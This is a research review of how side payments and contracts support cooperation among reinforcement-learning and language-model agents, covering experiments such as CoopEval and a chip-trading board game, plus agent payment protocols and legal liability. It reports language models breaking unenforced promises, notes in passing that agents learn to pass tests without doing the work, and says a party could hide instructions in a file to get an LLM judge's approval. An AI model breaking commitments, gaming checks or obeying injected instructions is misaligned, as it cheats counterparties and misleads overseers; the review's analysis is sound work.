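A single round of the repeated example with a temptation payoff of 11 shows why this works. Suppose A proposes that B pay it 3.9 if both cooperate, and that a lone defector pay its victim 9. The payoffs become:

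| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 10.9 to A, 3.1 to B | 9 to A, 2 to B |
| **A defects** | 2 to A, 9 to B | 3 to A, 3 to B |

Each agent now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. B accepts because it gets 3.1, compared with the 3 it would get if it refused and both agents defected. A ends with 10.9, more than the 7.9 it could get by defecting and paying B to cooperate.

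A can keep everything above the 3 that B would get by refusing, so A wants the total to be as large as possible. A's self-interest therefore leads to the largest total, as the theorem guarantees, but also to a very unequal division.

This result differs from Jackson and Wilkie's finding that free offers can't support cooperation when the temptation payoff is 11 because the rules for making offers differ. Jackson and Wilkie's players make separate offers at the same time, and each can promise only its own money, so each tries to defect and buy the other's cooperation. Under Haupt and colleagues' rules, A's contract can also commit B's money once B has agreed, and B can't make a competing offer. An earlier version of the work, *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), explains that the result no longer holds if several agents can propose contracts.

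The theorem also depends on its other assumptions. If contracts could impose fines of at most 2, a lone defector would still get at least 9, and no contract could sustain cooperation. If the contract couldn't depend on whether B cooperated, it couldn't fine B for defecting. For agents that observe only part of what happens, Haupt and colleagues prove the weaker result that richer sets of contracts lead to higher total payoffs.

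But a richer set of contracts also takes longer to explore. Agents that haven't learned how to act under a contract may do badly under it, and then learn to reject it even though it would have served them well. Haupt and colleagues therefore train agents in two stages, using a method called Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA). The agents first practise under many different contracts, then learn which ones to propose and accept.

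Haupt and colleagues tested MOCA in single-move games and in simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource. These experiments address whether agents can learn to use contracts that a program enforces, not whether they would honour contracts without that program.

### Payments chosen by the agents' owners

An agent doesn't have to learn how much to pay if its owner decides in advance. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) studies owners who each set a payment rule and then leave their agents to play the same game repeatedly. The agents use no-regret learning, which means that an agent's long-run average payoff is at least about as high as it could have got by always making the same move. In a prisoner's dilemma without payments, these agents learn to defect.

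In the repeated example, suppose A's owner sets a payment of 3.1 for every round in which B cooperates. If A defects, B now gets 3.1 by cooperating instead of 3 by defecting. If A cooperates, B gets 10.1 instead of 10. B's agent therefore learns to cooperate. A's agent learns to defect, since it has to pay for B's cooperation either way. A averages 6.9 and B 3.1, and their total rises from 6 to 10. Kolumbus and colleagues find the same pattern in their own example, where payments make both sides better off than mutual defection but don't necessarily produce the largest total.

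A's owner could teach both agents to cooperate instead. The owner would have to pay B just over 3 for cooperating and promise B a large sum whenever A defects, so that A also learns to cooperate. But A would then average slightly less than 4, so its owner would choose the arrangement in which A defects.

Kolumbus and colleagues give a general condition for when an owner can profit from steering all the agents to a particular outcome. The total payoff must rise by more than the other agents would gain, relative to their current payoffs, by best responding to that outcome. In the repeated example, mutual cooperation raises the total by 14 − 6 = 8, and B's best response would give B 10 − 3 = 7 more than it gets now, so A can make a small profit. With a temptation payoff of 11, both figures are 8 and A gains nothing.

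In two-player games, every equilibrium of the owners' payment game leaves both players at least as well off as without payments. An owner that did worse could restore the original game by returning whatever the other side paid. With more players, an owner may not be able to cancel payments between the others.

Payments can also hurt people outside the game, as Kolumbus and colleagues show with auctions. Suppose an item is worth 10 to A and 8 to B, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. If both bid honestly, A wins and pays 8. Now suppose A's owner promises B 0.1 whenever A bids 10 and B bids nothing, and a very large sum whenever A bids anything else. A's agent learns always to bid 10. B's agent could win only by paying more than the item is worth to it, so it learns to bid nothing and take the 0.1, and the seller gets nothing.

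If the winner pays its own bid, A's owner does best by paying B half of B's value, or 4, whenever B bids nothing. In the long run, A then averages 3.6 instead of 2, B averages 4 instead of 0, and the seller gets less than half of its usual 8. This result holds for a broad class of learning algorithms, and Kolumbus and colleagues' simulations of 100,000 auctions closely matched the predictions.

A mediator with its own money could steer the agents towards a higher total payoff, as in work by Zhang and others from 2023. Kolumbus and colleagues distinguish this steering from their own model, which has no outside funds. As with k-implementation, the cost depends on whether the desired outcome is already an equilibrium. If it is, the mediator would pay the agents only while they were learning, and its average cost per round would fall towards zero.

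### Enforcement, strangers and the last round

In all of these studies, a program carries out the transfers, so none of them tests whether a learning agent would keep a promise. They differ in how much the payer loses:

| | What makes the transfer happen | Does the payer bear the cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Lupu and Precup | The game passes on each gift immediately | Only under the zero-sum rule |
| Wang and colleagues | The game passes on each gift immediately | Yes |
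| Yang and colleagues | The training program adds the payment to the recipient's reward | Only the incentive function does |
| Sun and colleagues | The training program moves reward | Yes |
| Haupt and colleagues | A contract binds every agent once all accept | Yes, whichever agent the contract requires to pay |
| Kolumbus and colleagues | The owners' rules apply automatically | Yes |

Results from methods that create new reward are weak evidence about payments between firms, because a firm can't create the money it offers. Moving reward between agents is more realistic, but it differs from giving up something the giver needs. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) notes that research on gifting treats gifts only as reward, not as resources critical to the task. An agent that gives away computing time, for instance, may no longer be able to finish its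 own work.

Most of the experiments described here involve agents that learn together. In a partial exception, Yang and colleagues paired their agent with an ordinary learner, and the result suggests that a sophisticated payer may take advantage of a simpler partner. Kolumbus and colleagues' theorems cover different no-regret algorithms, but they assume that the agents' owners know the payoffs and keep the payment rules fixed long enough for the agents to learn. An agent that meets a stranger for fifteen rounds has no such opportunity to learn. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) studies how, without payments, an agent that learns only from its own reward can resist exploitation and still lead a defecting partner to cooperate.

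Even less research covers games in which the agents know which round is last. Sun and colleagues' game has no last round, and Kolumbus and colleagues consider long-run averages. Haupt and colleagues' theorem can cover a known last round if the agents observe the round number, since the agents accept one contract before round 1 and it binds them through round 15. But the theorem is about equilibria, so it doesn't guarantee that learning agents will find the right contract.

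A direct test would train agents on the repeated example and let them see the round number. Without payments, they would probably learn to defect in round 15 first and then in earlier rounds, much as people do with experience. The test could then compare a bonus paid in every round with one paid only if cooperation lasts to the end. The agents would discover the per-round bonus almost immediately, but they would probably have to learn to cooperate before the final bonus could influence them. Training might therefore start with a two-round game, where the final bonus is easier to find, and add earlier rounds one at a time.

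## Do language-model agents offer, keep and profit from such payments?

A language model can read an offer before it acts, so a bonus might influence it even if it has never earned one. But it still has to work out how the bonus changes the game's payoffs and, if it makes the offer itself, how large the payment should be. Researchers test these abilities by describing a game to several models and recording what they propose, sign and do.

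### Payments compared with other mechanisms

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, had six language models play four social dilemmas:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and its victim gets 0.
- In the public goods game, each of three players can give up 1 point to add 1.5 to a pot that all three share equally.
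- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both get that number. If not, one player gets the lower number plus 2 for having named it, and the other gets the lower number minus 2.
- In the trust game, an investor and a trustee choose at the same time. If the investor invests, each gets 10 if the trustee shares, but the trustee gets 20 and the investor nothing if it doesn't. Without the investment, they have only 8 between them.

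The models played each game once without any mechanism and then under several mechanisms. With repetition, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and see what happened in the last three rounds. With reputation, partners change every round, and each player sees its new partner's recent record. A fuller version also shows the records of the partner's earlier partners. With mediation, players can let a program move for them, and they know in advance what it will do for each number of players that use it. With contracts, players agree on payments for each action, and a program makes the payments.

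The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without a reasoning step, the older GPT-4o, and the small Qwen3-30B. Tewolde and colleagues ran nearly every combination of models three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions. The table converts their average payoffs into a share of the possible gain, where 0% means that everyone defects and 100% means that everyone cooperates:

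| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation (partner's record) | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation (fuller version) | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

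In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, these figures are also the rates of cooperation, because each cooperative move adds the same amount to the total. In the trust game, they measure only how often investors invested, because the total is 20 whenever the investor invests, even if the trustee keeps everything.

Without a mechanism, the newer models defected almost all the time, and only GPT-4o cooperated often. Contracts had the best average, mainly because of their results in the public goods game. They did little better than mediation in the two-player games, and repetition did best in the trust game.

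Tewolde and colleagues attribute the weaker results of mediation to GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which often failed to use the mediator even when doing so would have benefited them. This probably weakens mediation more in groups of three, because a sensible mediator cooperates only if everyone uses it. Neither model appears in 44% of randomly chosen pairs, compared with only 30% of randomly chosen trios.

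The differences in the table come from how the models behave, since game theory doesn't predict this ranking. Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts, mediation, repetition and the fuller version of reputation can all sustain complete cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Mechanisms that depend on further rounds can do so only if those rounds are likely enough. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium.

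### How the models write contracts

Each model proposes a contract that attaches a number to each action. If the number is positive, the other players pay that amount to whoever takes the action. If it is negative, whoever takes the action pays the others. The models then vote for every proposal they approve of, and the program picks the one with the most votes, breaking ties at random. The contract takes effect only if every player signs it.

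In the prisoner's dilemma, a good contract has each player pay the other 2 for cooperating and nothing for defecting. Like the bonus paid in every round of the repeated example, this makes cooperating better whatever the other player does. The payments cancel when both cooperate.

The models usually proposed a contract that made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other player did. They succeeded in 81% of proposals in the prisoner's dilemma and 94% in the public goods game. They had more trouble with the trust game, where the success rate was 83% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and between 50% and 67% for the others. The trust game requires a much larger payment, since a trustee gains 10 by keeping the proceeds, while a player in the prisoner's dilemma gains 1 by defecting.

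A group often needs only one model that can write a good proposal, because the others only have to recognize it. In most games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and players signed the winning contract even more often. Once the contract is signed, a player only has to choose the action that pays more.

But a contract can complicate an easy problem. Tewolde and colleagues included a Stag Hunt, in which players need only trust each other to choose the better of two equilibria. The average payoff was 3.7 out of 5 without a mechanism and 4.3 with contracts, but at least 4.7 with each of the other mechanisms. Contracts barely changed the results of GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. For less capable agents, a bonus may therefore work less well than letting them meet repeatedly.

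### Which models profited

Contracts increased the total payoff, but they didn't benefit every model equally. On average across the four dilemmas, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning got 114% of the gain it would have made if everyone had cooperated, while GPT-4o got only 45%.

A model can get more than 100% when its partner signs a contract and then defects. Suppose a contract in the prisoner's dilemma pays 5 for cooperating. Two cooperators still get 2 each, but if one player defects by mistake, it ends with 3 − 5 = −2 and its partner gets 5. Competent agents lose nothing from an unnecessarily large bonus, and they gain points from agents that make mistakes.

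Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56%, mainly because of the public goods game, where it ended with 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. Qwen3-30B ended with 1.78 in the same game. Tewolde and colleagues say that Claude could be "overly nice" under contracts. But this is weak evidence about the model, because each of these combinations was run only three times and Claude's result varied a great deal.

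Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users gradually switching to whichever models earned more. With contracts, mediation or repetition, the remaining mix of models achieved at least 99% of the possible gain. Without any of these mechanisms, the figure fell from 7% to 2%. The simulation changed only how common each model was, not how it played, so it suggests that market pressure could favor cooperative agents once suitable rules are in place.

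### Where repetition stops working

The models cooperated well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but much less when their partners changed. After a partner had defected, they defected against it 80% to 100% of the time. But they cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record. An agent that meets such partners gains little by protecting its reputation, which is a problem for arrangements that rely on reputation to make a payer keep its word.

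More information made this worse, as the lower scores for the fuller version of reputation show. A greater chance of playing again didn't help either, although in theory it should make cooperation easier. In the prisoner's dilemma with changing partners, cooperation fell from 54% to 32% when the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%.

When agents kept the same partner throughout, the chance of another round made no consistent difference to cooperation. This is less surprising, because grim trigger sustains cooperation in this game whenever that chance is at least (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2. Tewolde and colleagues tested only 70%, 80% and 90%, so a model that calculated perfectly could have cooperated at all three.

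### Do the models keep promises that nobody enforces?

In the board game that Wyse and colleagues built, agents can promise to pay for some of their partner's moves and then refuse. One agent starts with 14 red and 2 green chips, the other with 14 blue and 2 green. An agent that reaches the far corner of the four-by-four board gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left. Otherwise it gets nothing. Each promised chip is therefore a side payment that lowers the payer's score by 5 points.

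Wyse and colleagues used 80 boards. On 20 of them neither agent needs help, on another 20 both do, and on the remaining 40 only the blue agent does. Each of six models played with a copy of itself, usually once per board for each type of contract, though GPT-4.1 played five times. The researchers told each model that it was selfish and should help only if it would strictly benefit.

The table shows how often each model broke its promises without a contract. It also shows the agents' combined score as a fraction of the maximum, first without a contract and then with a program-enforced contract that lists who pays for which square.

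| | Broken promises | Score without a contract | Score with an enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13% | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 39% | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53% | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 94% | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| All models | 32% | 0.77 | 0.89 |

All six models had the same instructions, so the wording of the prompt can't explain why one broke 1% of its promises and another broke 94%. The models may have broken some of these promises because they lacked the chips to keep them, rather than deliberately.

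Keeping promises wasn't enough to do well. Llama 4 Scout scored higher than GPT-4.1 even though it broke more than twice as large a share of its promises. An agent can also fail by never proposing useful trades or by turning them down.

The enforced contracts mostly helped the models that had done badly without them. The contracts don't seem to have made the models much more trustworthy, because agents still broke 29% of the promises that their contracts didn't cover. But agents with a contract made 38% fewer such promises.

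When only the blue agent needed help, an enforced contract raised its average score by 68% but didn't significantly change the red agent's. In almost half of these contracts, each agent paid for the same number of squares, even though the red agent could have finished alone. A more calculating red agent might have demanded better terms or refused to sign.

### Why contracts in ordinary language did worse

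On the 20 boards where both agents needed help, both finished in 61% of games without a contract and in 79% when the contract was an enforced list of squares. When the contract was left in ordinary language for another model to interpret, both finished in only 46%.

Both types of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, or 1.3 for each agent, so the problem wasn't that agents agreed to less. But each agent needed two chips from its partner, so most pairs had to arrange further help during the game. Agents with a list of squares proposed 3.0 further arrangements per game and accepted 1.4, while agents with an agreement in ordinary language proposed only 1.4 and accepted 0.7.

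When agents declined to trade, their written reasoning cited the contract as a reason they didn't need to in 94% of cases with ordinary-language contracts and 74% with contracts in list form. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the agents relied too heavily on the agreement. The rate may be lower with a list because both agents had to look at the listed squares and accept them, which makes a missing square easier to notice. With ordinary language, the agents had only their conversation to go by.

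The model that interpreted the agreements probably wasn't the cause. Of the 1,155 moves it approved, Wyse and colleagues found only three that the agreement didn't cover. But this check doesn't catch moves that the model wrongly refused, which could also leave an agent stranded.

### When the agents pay in points

In the contract closest to a cooperation bonus, agents transfer points at the end of the game. Before anyone moves, each agent can agree to give the other up to 20 points if the agent making the promise reaches its goal. If the blue agent promises 10 points, the red agent loses 5 by giving blue the one chip it needs but receives 10, for a net gain of 5. The blue agent also gains, because finishing is worth at least 20 points and failing is worth nothing.

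These contracts made almost no difference to the combined score, which was 0.78 with them and 0.77 without any contract. On boards where only the blue agent needed help, both agents did better than the best they could have done alone in just 10% of games, compared with 0% with no contract and 6% with an enforced list of squares.

Part of the reason may be that these contracts bind the payer but not the recipient. The red agent will receive points if the blue agent finishes, but it still has to realize that it should help. The clearest test is when one agent controls the squares next to the goal and no longer needs its partner. Without a contract, such agents broke 30% of their promises to help the partner across. When a contract offered them points, they still broke 21%, even though any payment above 5 points would have made up for the loss of a chip.

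The terms were often one-sided. On the boards where only the blue agent needed help, 39% of these contracts (74% for the two Qwen models) gave points to just one agent. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, the red agent first demanded 20 points for its help and settled for 18, while promising nothing in return. Red agents gained a net 7.4 points on average when they made take-it-or-leave-it offers.

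Moving first also helped. The red agent, which always opened the negotiation, secured about 60% of the points even on boards where the two agents were in equal positions. The stronger agent negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points when each copy of GPT-4.1 could see the other's position, chips and best route, compared with 5.1 when this information was hidden. An owner whose agent badly needs help may therefore get better terms by hiding the extent of that need.

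### What happens when a reliable model meets an unreliable one

Models from different developers will have to interact, so Wyse and colleagues also paired GPT-4.1 with two other models on the boards where both agents need help. Haiku 4.5 kept all 81 of its promises to GPT-4.1, which kept 70–78% of its own. Qwen-3-30B kept 6 of its 102 promises when it moved first and none of its 31 when it moved second.

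The average scores show what this meant for GPT-4.1, depending on which model moved first:

| Contract | GPT-4.1 first: GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 first: Qwen-3-30B | Qwen-3-30B first: GPT-4.1 | Qwen-3-30B first: Qwen-3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 51.5 |
| Points at the end | 0.1 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 34.6 |
| Ordinary language | 22.8 | 20.2 | 25.8 | 53.0 |
| Enforced list of squares | 54.0 | 47.2 | 48.5 | 65.2 |

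When Qwen-3-30B moved first without a contract, it let GPT-4.1 pay for its moves and then stopped cooperating. The points contract didn't protect GPT-4.1, which suggests that Qwen-3-30B either didn't understand the incentive or didn't act on it. A contract that enforced the moves themselves worked much better, and even Qwen-3-30B, which had been breaking its promises, earned more. An owner who doesn't know how a partner responds to incentives should therefore prefer a contract that guarantees the partner's help over one that only rewards it.

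### Rewards that come from the designer

Some systems that reward language models for cooperating don't use side payments. In *Everyone Contributes!* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2025), several models work on one task in a fixed order. Each receives the work of the previous model, or of all earlier models, and adds its own. The last model's output is the team's answer.

This resembles a public goods game because a model bears the cost of its own effort while the whole team benefits from a good answer. Liang and colleagues therefore give each model a reward with four parts:

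reward = −(cost of its own work) + (its share of a reward for the final score) − (a penalty if the final score is too low) + (a bonus for its own contribution).

In the first version, the bonus grows with the square of the model's own score. In the conference version, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) instead multiply the model's score by the team's final score, so good work earns a larger bonus when the team does well.

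All of these rewards come from the designer. After each task, a training program scores the contributions, calculates the rewards and uses them to adjust how each model is run. A bonus for one model does not reduce another's reward, so separate firms using the formula with real money would need someone to fund the bonuses.

The first version includes a proof that, if the rewards and penalty are large enough, the game has a unique subgame-perfect equilibrium in which every model contributes and the task succeeds. The proof relies heavily on its assumptions. One is that a language model always produces something of at least minimal quality when prompted, which rules out a contribution of zero. Another is that each model gains more from its share of any improvement in the final score than it loses by producing an equal improvement in its own score. For the last model, whose own score is the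 final score, this removes the reason to free-ride even without the bonus.

Liang and colleagues report that their trained teams did better than single models and other cooperation methods on tests of programming, factual knowledge, mathematics and language understanding. This is evidence about training a team, but it doesn't show that independent agents would pay each other to contribute.

### Do the models reason backward?

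A final bonus is needed when agents foresee that cooperation will break down at the end. If language models don't reason backward from a known end, they might cooperate longer without a bonus, as people often do. They might also fail to see why a bonus in round 15 should affect what they do in round 1.

The models in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments can follow short chains of this kind. In the trust game without a mechanism, investors invested only about 9% of the time, apparently because they foresaw that the trustee would keep the money. The traveler's dilemma takes more steps. Naming 5 is never better than naming 4 and is sometimes worse. Once both players rule out 5, naming 4 is likewise never better than naming 3 and sometimes worse, and the same reasoning then rules out 3 in favor of 2. Most models named 2 or a number close to it, and the lower of the two players' numbers averaged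 2.2.

However, both games last only one round, and the models' training data may contain many discussions of similar games. The prompts omitted the games' names and used neutral labels for the actions, but a model could still recognize the games from their payoffs. In one response, Gemini 3 Flash named the prisoner's dilemma.

Wyse and colleagues' results suggest otherwise. An agent that controls the squares next to the goal and no longer needs its partner gains nothing by keeping a promise, yet without a contract such agents broke only 30% of their promises. The overall rate was similar, at 32%, although the two figures cover different sets of boards. If the models had been looking ahead to the end of the game, they should have broken far more promises at that point, and their partners should have foreseen this and asked for more protection.

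The centipede game tests backward reasoning more directly. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) uses two versions of the game, each with six decision points, and measures how likely a model is to take or pass at each point. One version ends in an equal split, which encourages players to keep passing, while the other ends in a way that encourages them to take before their partner does. Backward induction leads to taking at once in both versions, so a model whose choices depend on the ending is not using backward induction.

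Tewolde and colleagues' repeated games can't settle the question, because the prompts didn't identify the last round. The program ran 15 rounds and gave later ones less weight, but the models were told only that another round was 80% likely. Replacing that statement in the prompts with the number of rounds remaining would give the game a known end.

The same experiment could then test a bonus that any earlier defection cancels. With these payoffs, a bonus in round 15 alone would be too weak, because a player in round 14 would get 4 whether it cooperated (2 + 2) or defected (3 + 1). Bonuses of slightly more than 1 in both of the last two rounds would be enough, because a player in round 13 would then get 6 by cooperating to the end and 5 by defecting. If models still defected in round 13 despite these bonuses, this would suggest that they had trouble seeing how the bonuses affect earlier rounds.

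### Payments that these experiments leave out

In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, a contract attaches the same payment to an action whichever player takes it, so one player can't offer the other a bonus without accepting the same terms for itself. The contract takes effect only once both players sign. These rules exclude the separate offers that, in Jackson and Wilkie's model, lead players to defect and pay each other to cooperate.

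Allowing separate offers wouldn't be enough to test that problem, because a player in this prisoner's dilemma could get at most 3 − 1 = 2 by defecting and paying its partner to cooperate, the same as it gets when both cooperate. Raising the lone defector's payoff to 3.5 would make this exploitative offer worth 2.5. The experiment could then test whether models discover it, as one of Yang and colleagues' reinforcement-learning agents did.

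Wyse and colleagues' points contracts can be one-sided, but the agents negotiate them only once, before the first move, so an agent can't break an agreement, apologize and propose a new one. Wyse and colleagues list renegotiation, repeated games and penalties for defection among subjects for future work. Most models signed readily, accepting a contract in 86% of negotiations on average. This is a reason for concern, because models that agree so readily might also agree to restore a cancelled bonus.

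All the models in these two studies came out in 2025 or earlier, and several were small or inexpensive even then. Newer models will probably design better contracts and make fewer mistakes, but they may also be better at finding one-sided offers and times when breaking a promise is profitable.

Unlike parties to a real transaction, the models also played for points they couldn't spend. They were told to maximize their own score, and neither study varied those instructions. An agent told to protect a firm's customers or keep to a budget might value the same bonus differently, so the firm should test its own agent before relying on bonuses.

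## What would make such payments dependable in deployed systems?

Suppose A and B act for two firms that sell through the same shops. Each week, A can send its firm's sales records to B, which can merge them with its own firm's records and return the result. This is the two-move example with each point worth $100. If A sends nothing, each firm gains $200. If B returns the merged data, A's firm gains $600 and B's gains $500. If B keeps the data, B's firm gains $700 and A's gains nothing. A therefore offers B a $250 bonus for returning the merged data by Friday.

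### What the owner authorizes

A's owner has to let A spend $250 on this without letting it spend on anything else. Google designed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for problems of this kind and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. Version 0.2, which PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* dates to 28 April, covers payments an agent makes when no human is present.

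Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the owner signs a mandate, a digital document that limits what the agent may buy and how much it may pay. The owner signs it on a screen that no language model controls. The mandate names the agent's cryptographic key, so another agent can't use the mandate. The agent later signs for a particular purchase, and ordinary code checks that the purchase falls within the limits.

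AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the available limits, including approved recipients, a range of amounts, a total budget and the dates on which the agent may pay. A's owner could allow a single payment of up to $250 to B's firm this month, but none of the limits depends on whether B has returned the data. AP2 authorizes purchases, so A would have to buy B's cooperation as an item at a checkout. Developers can add new kinds of limit, such as one requiring proof of delivery, but somebody would first have to define what counts as proof.

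Long contracts fit the protocol less well. AP2 recommends that a mandate expire as soon as the task allows, but a bonus for fifteen weekly deliveries needs either an authorization that lasts fifteen weeks or money that the owner sets aside at the start.

### Where the money waits

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, created x402, which builds payments into ordinary web requests. In July 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) launched a foundation with 40 members to maintain it. Coinbase's *x402* describes the usual sequence. A requests the data, B's server replies with a price, and A repeats the request with a signed payment. The server then checks the payment, does the work, collects the money and returns the result.

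A therefore pays before it sees the data. Coinbase describes these payments as irreversible and leaves refunds to the seller. According to Cloudflare, the intermediary that processes them never holds the money, so it cannot refund A if B sends an empty file. The documentation for MPP, a related protocol, lists one-time charges, pay-as-you-go sessions and subscriptions, which are all ways to buy access.

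A newer x402 scheme does support a conditional bonus. A developer known as A1igator (2026) proposed it in March in *Add authCapture scheme specification*, and the project adopted it in May. The specification, titled *Scheme*, lets A pay into escrow first. A designated party, which can be a program, then releases the money to B or returns it to A, and A can reclaim it after a deadline. The scheme doesn't specify what that party must check. The recipient's side chooses the party, so A should find out who it is before signing.

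Coinbase offers a similar service that can also release a payment in parts. In an example from its *Payment Sessions*, the seller collects $60 and then $30 of a $100 hold, and the remaining $10 is canceled. A missed deadline blocks further action but doesn't close the payment, so an agent that shuts down early could leave money on hold.

For agents that deal with each other repeatedly, an x402 scheme lets A make one deposit and sign a voucher with each request. Each voucher covers the running total, and B can redeem many of them at once. This makes it much cheaper to pay a bonus in every round, although A still risks one payment at a time.

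The closest match to a cooperation bonus is a draft standard for Ethereum, a public blockchain (a shared ledger that can also run programs). *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a client name an evaluator at the start and lock up money for a job. A provider then submits the work, and the evaluator approves or rejects it. If the evaluator doesn't decide by the deadline, the client gets the money back.

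In the data exchange, this default favors A, because B can deliver and still lose its bonus if the evaluator is slow. The standard also lets A name itself as the evaluator. A could then take the data, reject the work and keep the $250, as in the three-move game, so B should insist on a different evaluator.

The sample code that Crapis and colleagues provide has further weaknesses:

- It can pay the evaluator a fee, but only for approving the work, which gives the evaluator a reason to approve bad work.
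- An administrator can raise the fees after B has started, up to the whole $250.
- An administrator can also replace the program that holds the money.
- The written standard makes A state the price it expects when it locks up the money, so that B can't raise the price at the last moment. The sample code leaves out this check.

Firms that adopt the standard should fix these problems first, or they will have moved the commitment problem from A to the administrator.

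| | What releases the money | How A can get it back | Who checks B's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | A purchase within the owner's limits | Depends on the payment method | Nobody |
| x402, fixed price | A valid signed payment | B chooses to return it | Nobody |
| x402, authCapture | A designated party's decision | Cancellation, refund or deadline | The designated party, if its rules require it |
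| ERC-8183 | The evaluator's approval | Rejection or deadline | The evaluator |

Even ERC-8183 covers only one job at a time, and a participant in the *ERC-8183* discussion thread suggested supporting linked jobs. The bonus for the repeated example needs linked jobs because each agent pays the other, which requires two jobs, and a defection by either agent has to cancel both. The firms could name one program as the evaluator of both jobs and have it reject both after any defection, but they would have to write that program themselves.

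### Evidence and disputes

Existing protocols produce good evidence about payments. AP2's mandates and receipts show what the owner authorized and what the agent bought, and x402 can add signed offers and receipts. But these records would still be valid if B returned last year's sales figures, because they don't verify that the delivered work is correct. According to CryptoSlate, none of the proposed ways of verifying outcomes has become a settled standard.

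The firms can reduce the problem by writing conditions that code can test. For instance, they could require the file to arrive by noon on Friday, include every shop, and come within 1% of the totals that the shops themselves report. The last condition is the most useful because agents sometimes learn to satisfy a test without doing the work, and B doesn't control the shops' figures.

Some conditions, such as "clean enough to use", need judgment. A language model could judge them, but B could hide instructions in the file for the model to approve it. If many firms rely on the same model, one such trick would work against all of them. Even if nobody cheats, a 5% error rate over 10,000 contracts worth $250 each means wrong decisions on 500 contracts, worth $125,000 in total. Wyse and colleagues' agents also did worse with ordinary-language contracts, partly because they relied on the contracts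 too heavily.

AP2 requires all verification to happen in deterministic code, which always gives the same result for the same input. A language model could therefore take part only by issuing a signed verdict, and the code would check the signature but not whether the verdict is correct.

AP2 leaves disputes outside its scope, and ERC-8183 provides no way to appeal a rejection. Two proposals aim to fill these gaps, although both are individual submissions to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which hasn't endorsed them. *Verified Commerce for Agent Protocols (VCAP)* describes escrow that releases or refunds money after an automatic check of the work. Under *ADRP* (2026), an agent can flag a problem, but only its owner can file a binding dispute, for a fee. An arbitrator then decides whether to release, refund or split the money.

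Human involvement prevents agents from flooding the arbitrator with claims, but it makes small disputes too expensive to pursue. If an evaluator wrongly denies B $250 and B has a 90% chance of winning, filing is worthwhile only if the fee and the owner's time together cost less than $225. For a bonus of $2.50, the limit is $2.25. Firms with many small contracts might do better to settle disputed payments together once a month.

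### Who owes the money?

A's promise binds the firm that uses A, because A itself can't owe money. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every US state has adopted, programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed its terms. So if B returns the data, A's firm probably owes the $250, even if nobody at the firm knew about the offer.

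A firm can't easily avoid a payment its AI agent promised by blaming the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about claiming a discount. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but the same reasoning would apply to a promised bonus.

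Courts may also enforce a promise that no sensible person would have made. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange caused programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, but Singapore's Court of Appeal held that it had no right to do so. Since programs have no knowledge of their own, the court looked at what the programmer had known and found that he hadn't set out to exploit a mistake.

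If A mistakenly promised B $25,000, A's owner would have a better defence if B had been told that A could spend only $250. But AP2 sends the payment limits to the companies that process the payment, so B may never receive them. A's owner should therefore have A state its limit in every offer.

### Many identities, or the same identity with a new agent

An operator can pose as several agents to collect several bonuses. Suppose A's owner shares $250 equally among the agents that contribute data. If B and C each contribute half the data, they get $125 each. If B's operator divides its half among nine agents, the operator gets $225 and C gets $25. Paying in proportion to the amount of usable data would restore the equal split, because dividing a contribution doesn't make it larger.

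This remedy doesn't work for a bonus that rewards new partners, because every new name qualifies. A blockchain address costs almost nothing. Crapis and colleagues recommend a separate standard for identity and reputation, but a bad record attached to one address doesn't follow the operator to the next. A's owner could deal only with registered companies, or pay the bonus only after a partner has cooperated for so long that starting over under a new name wouldn't be worthwhile.

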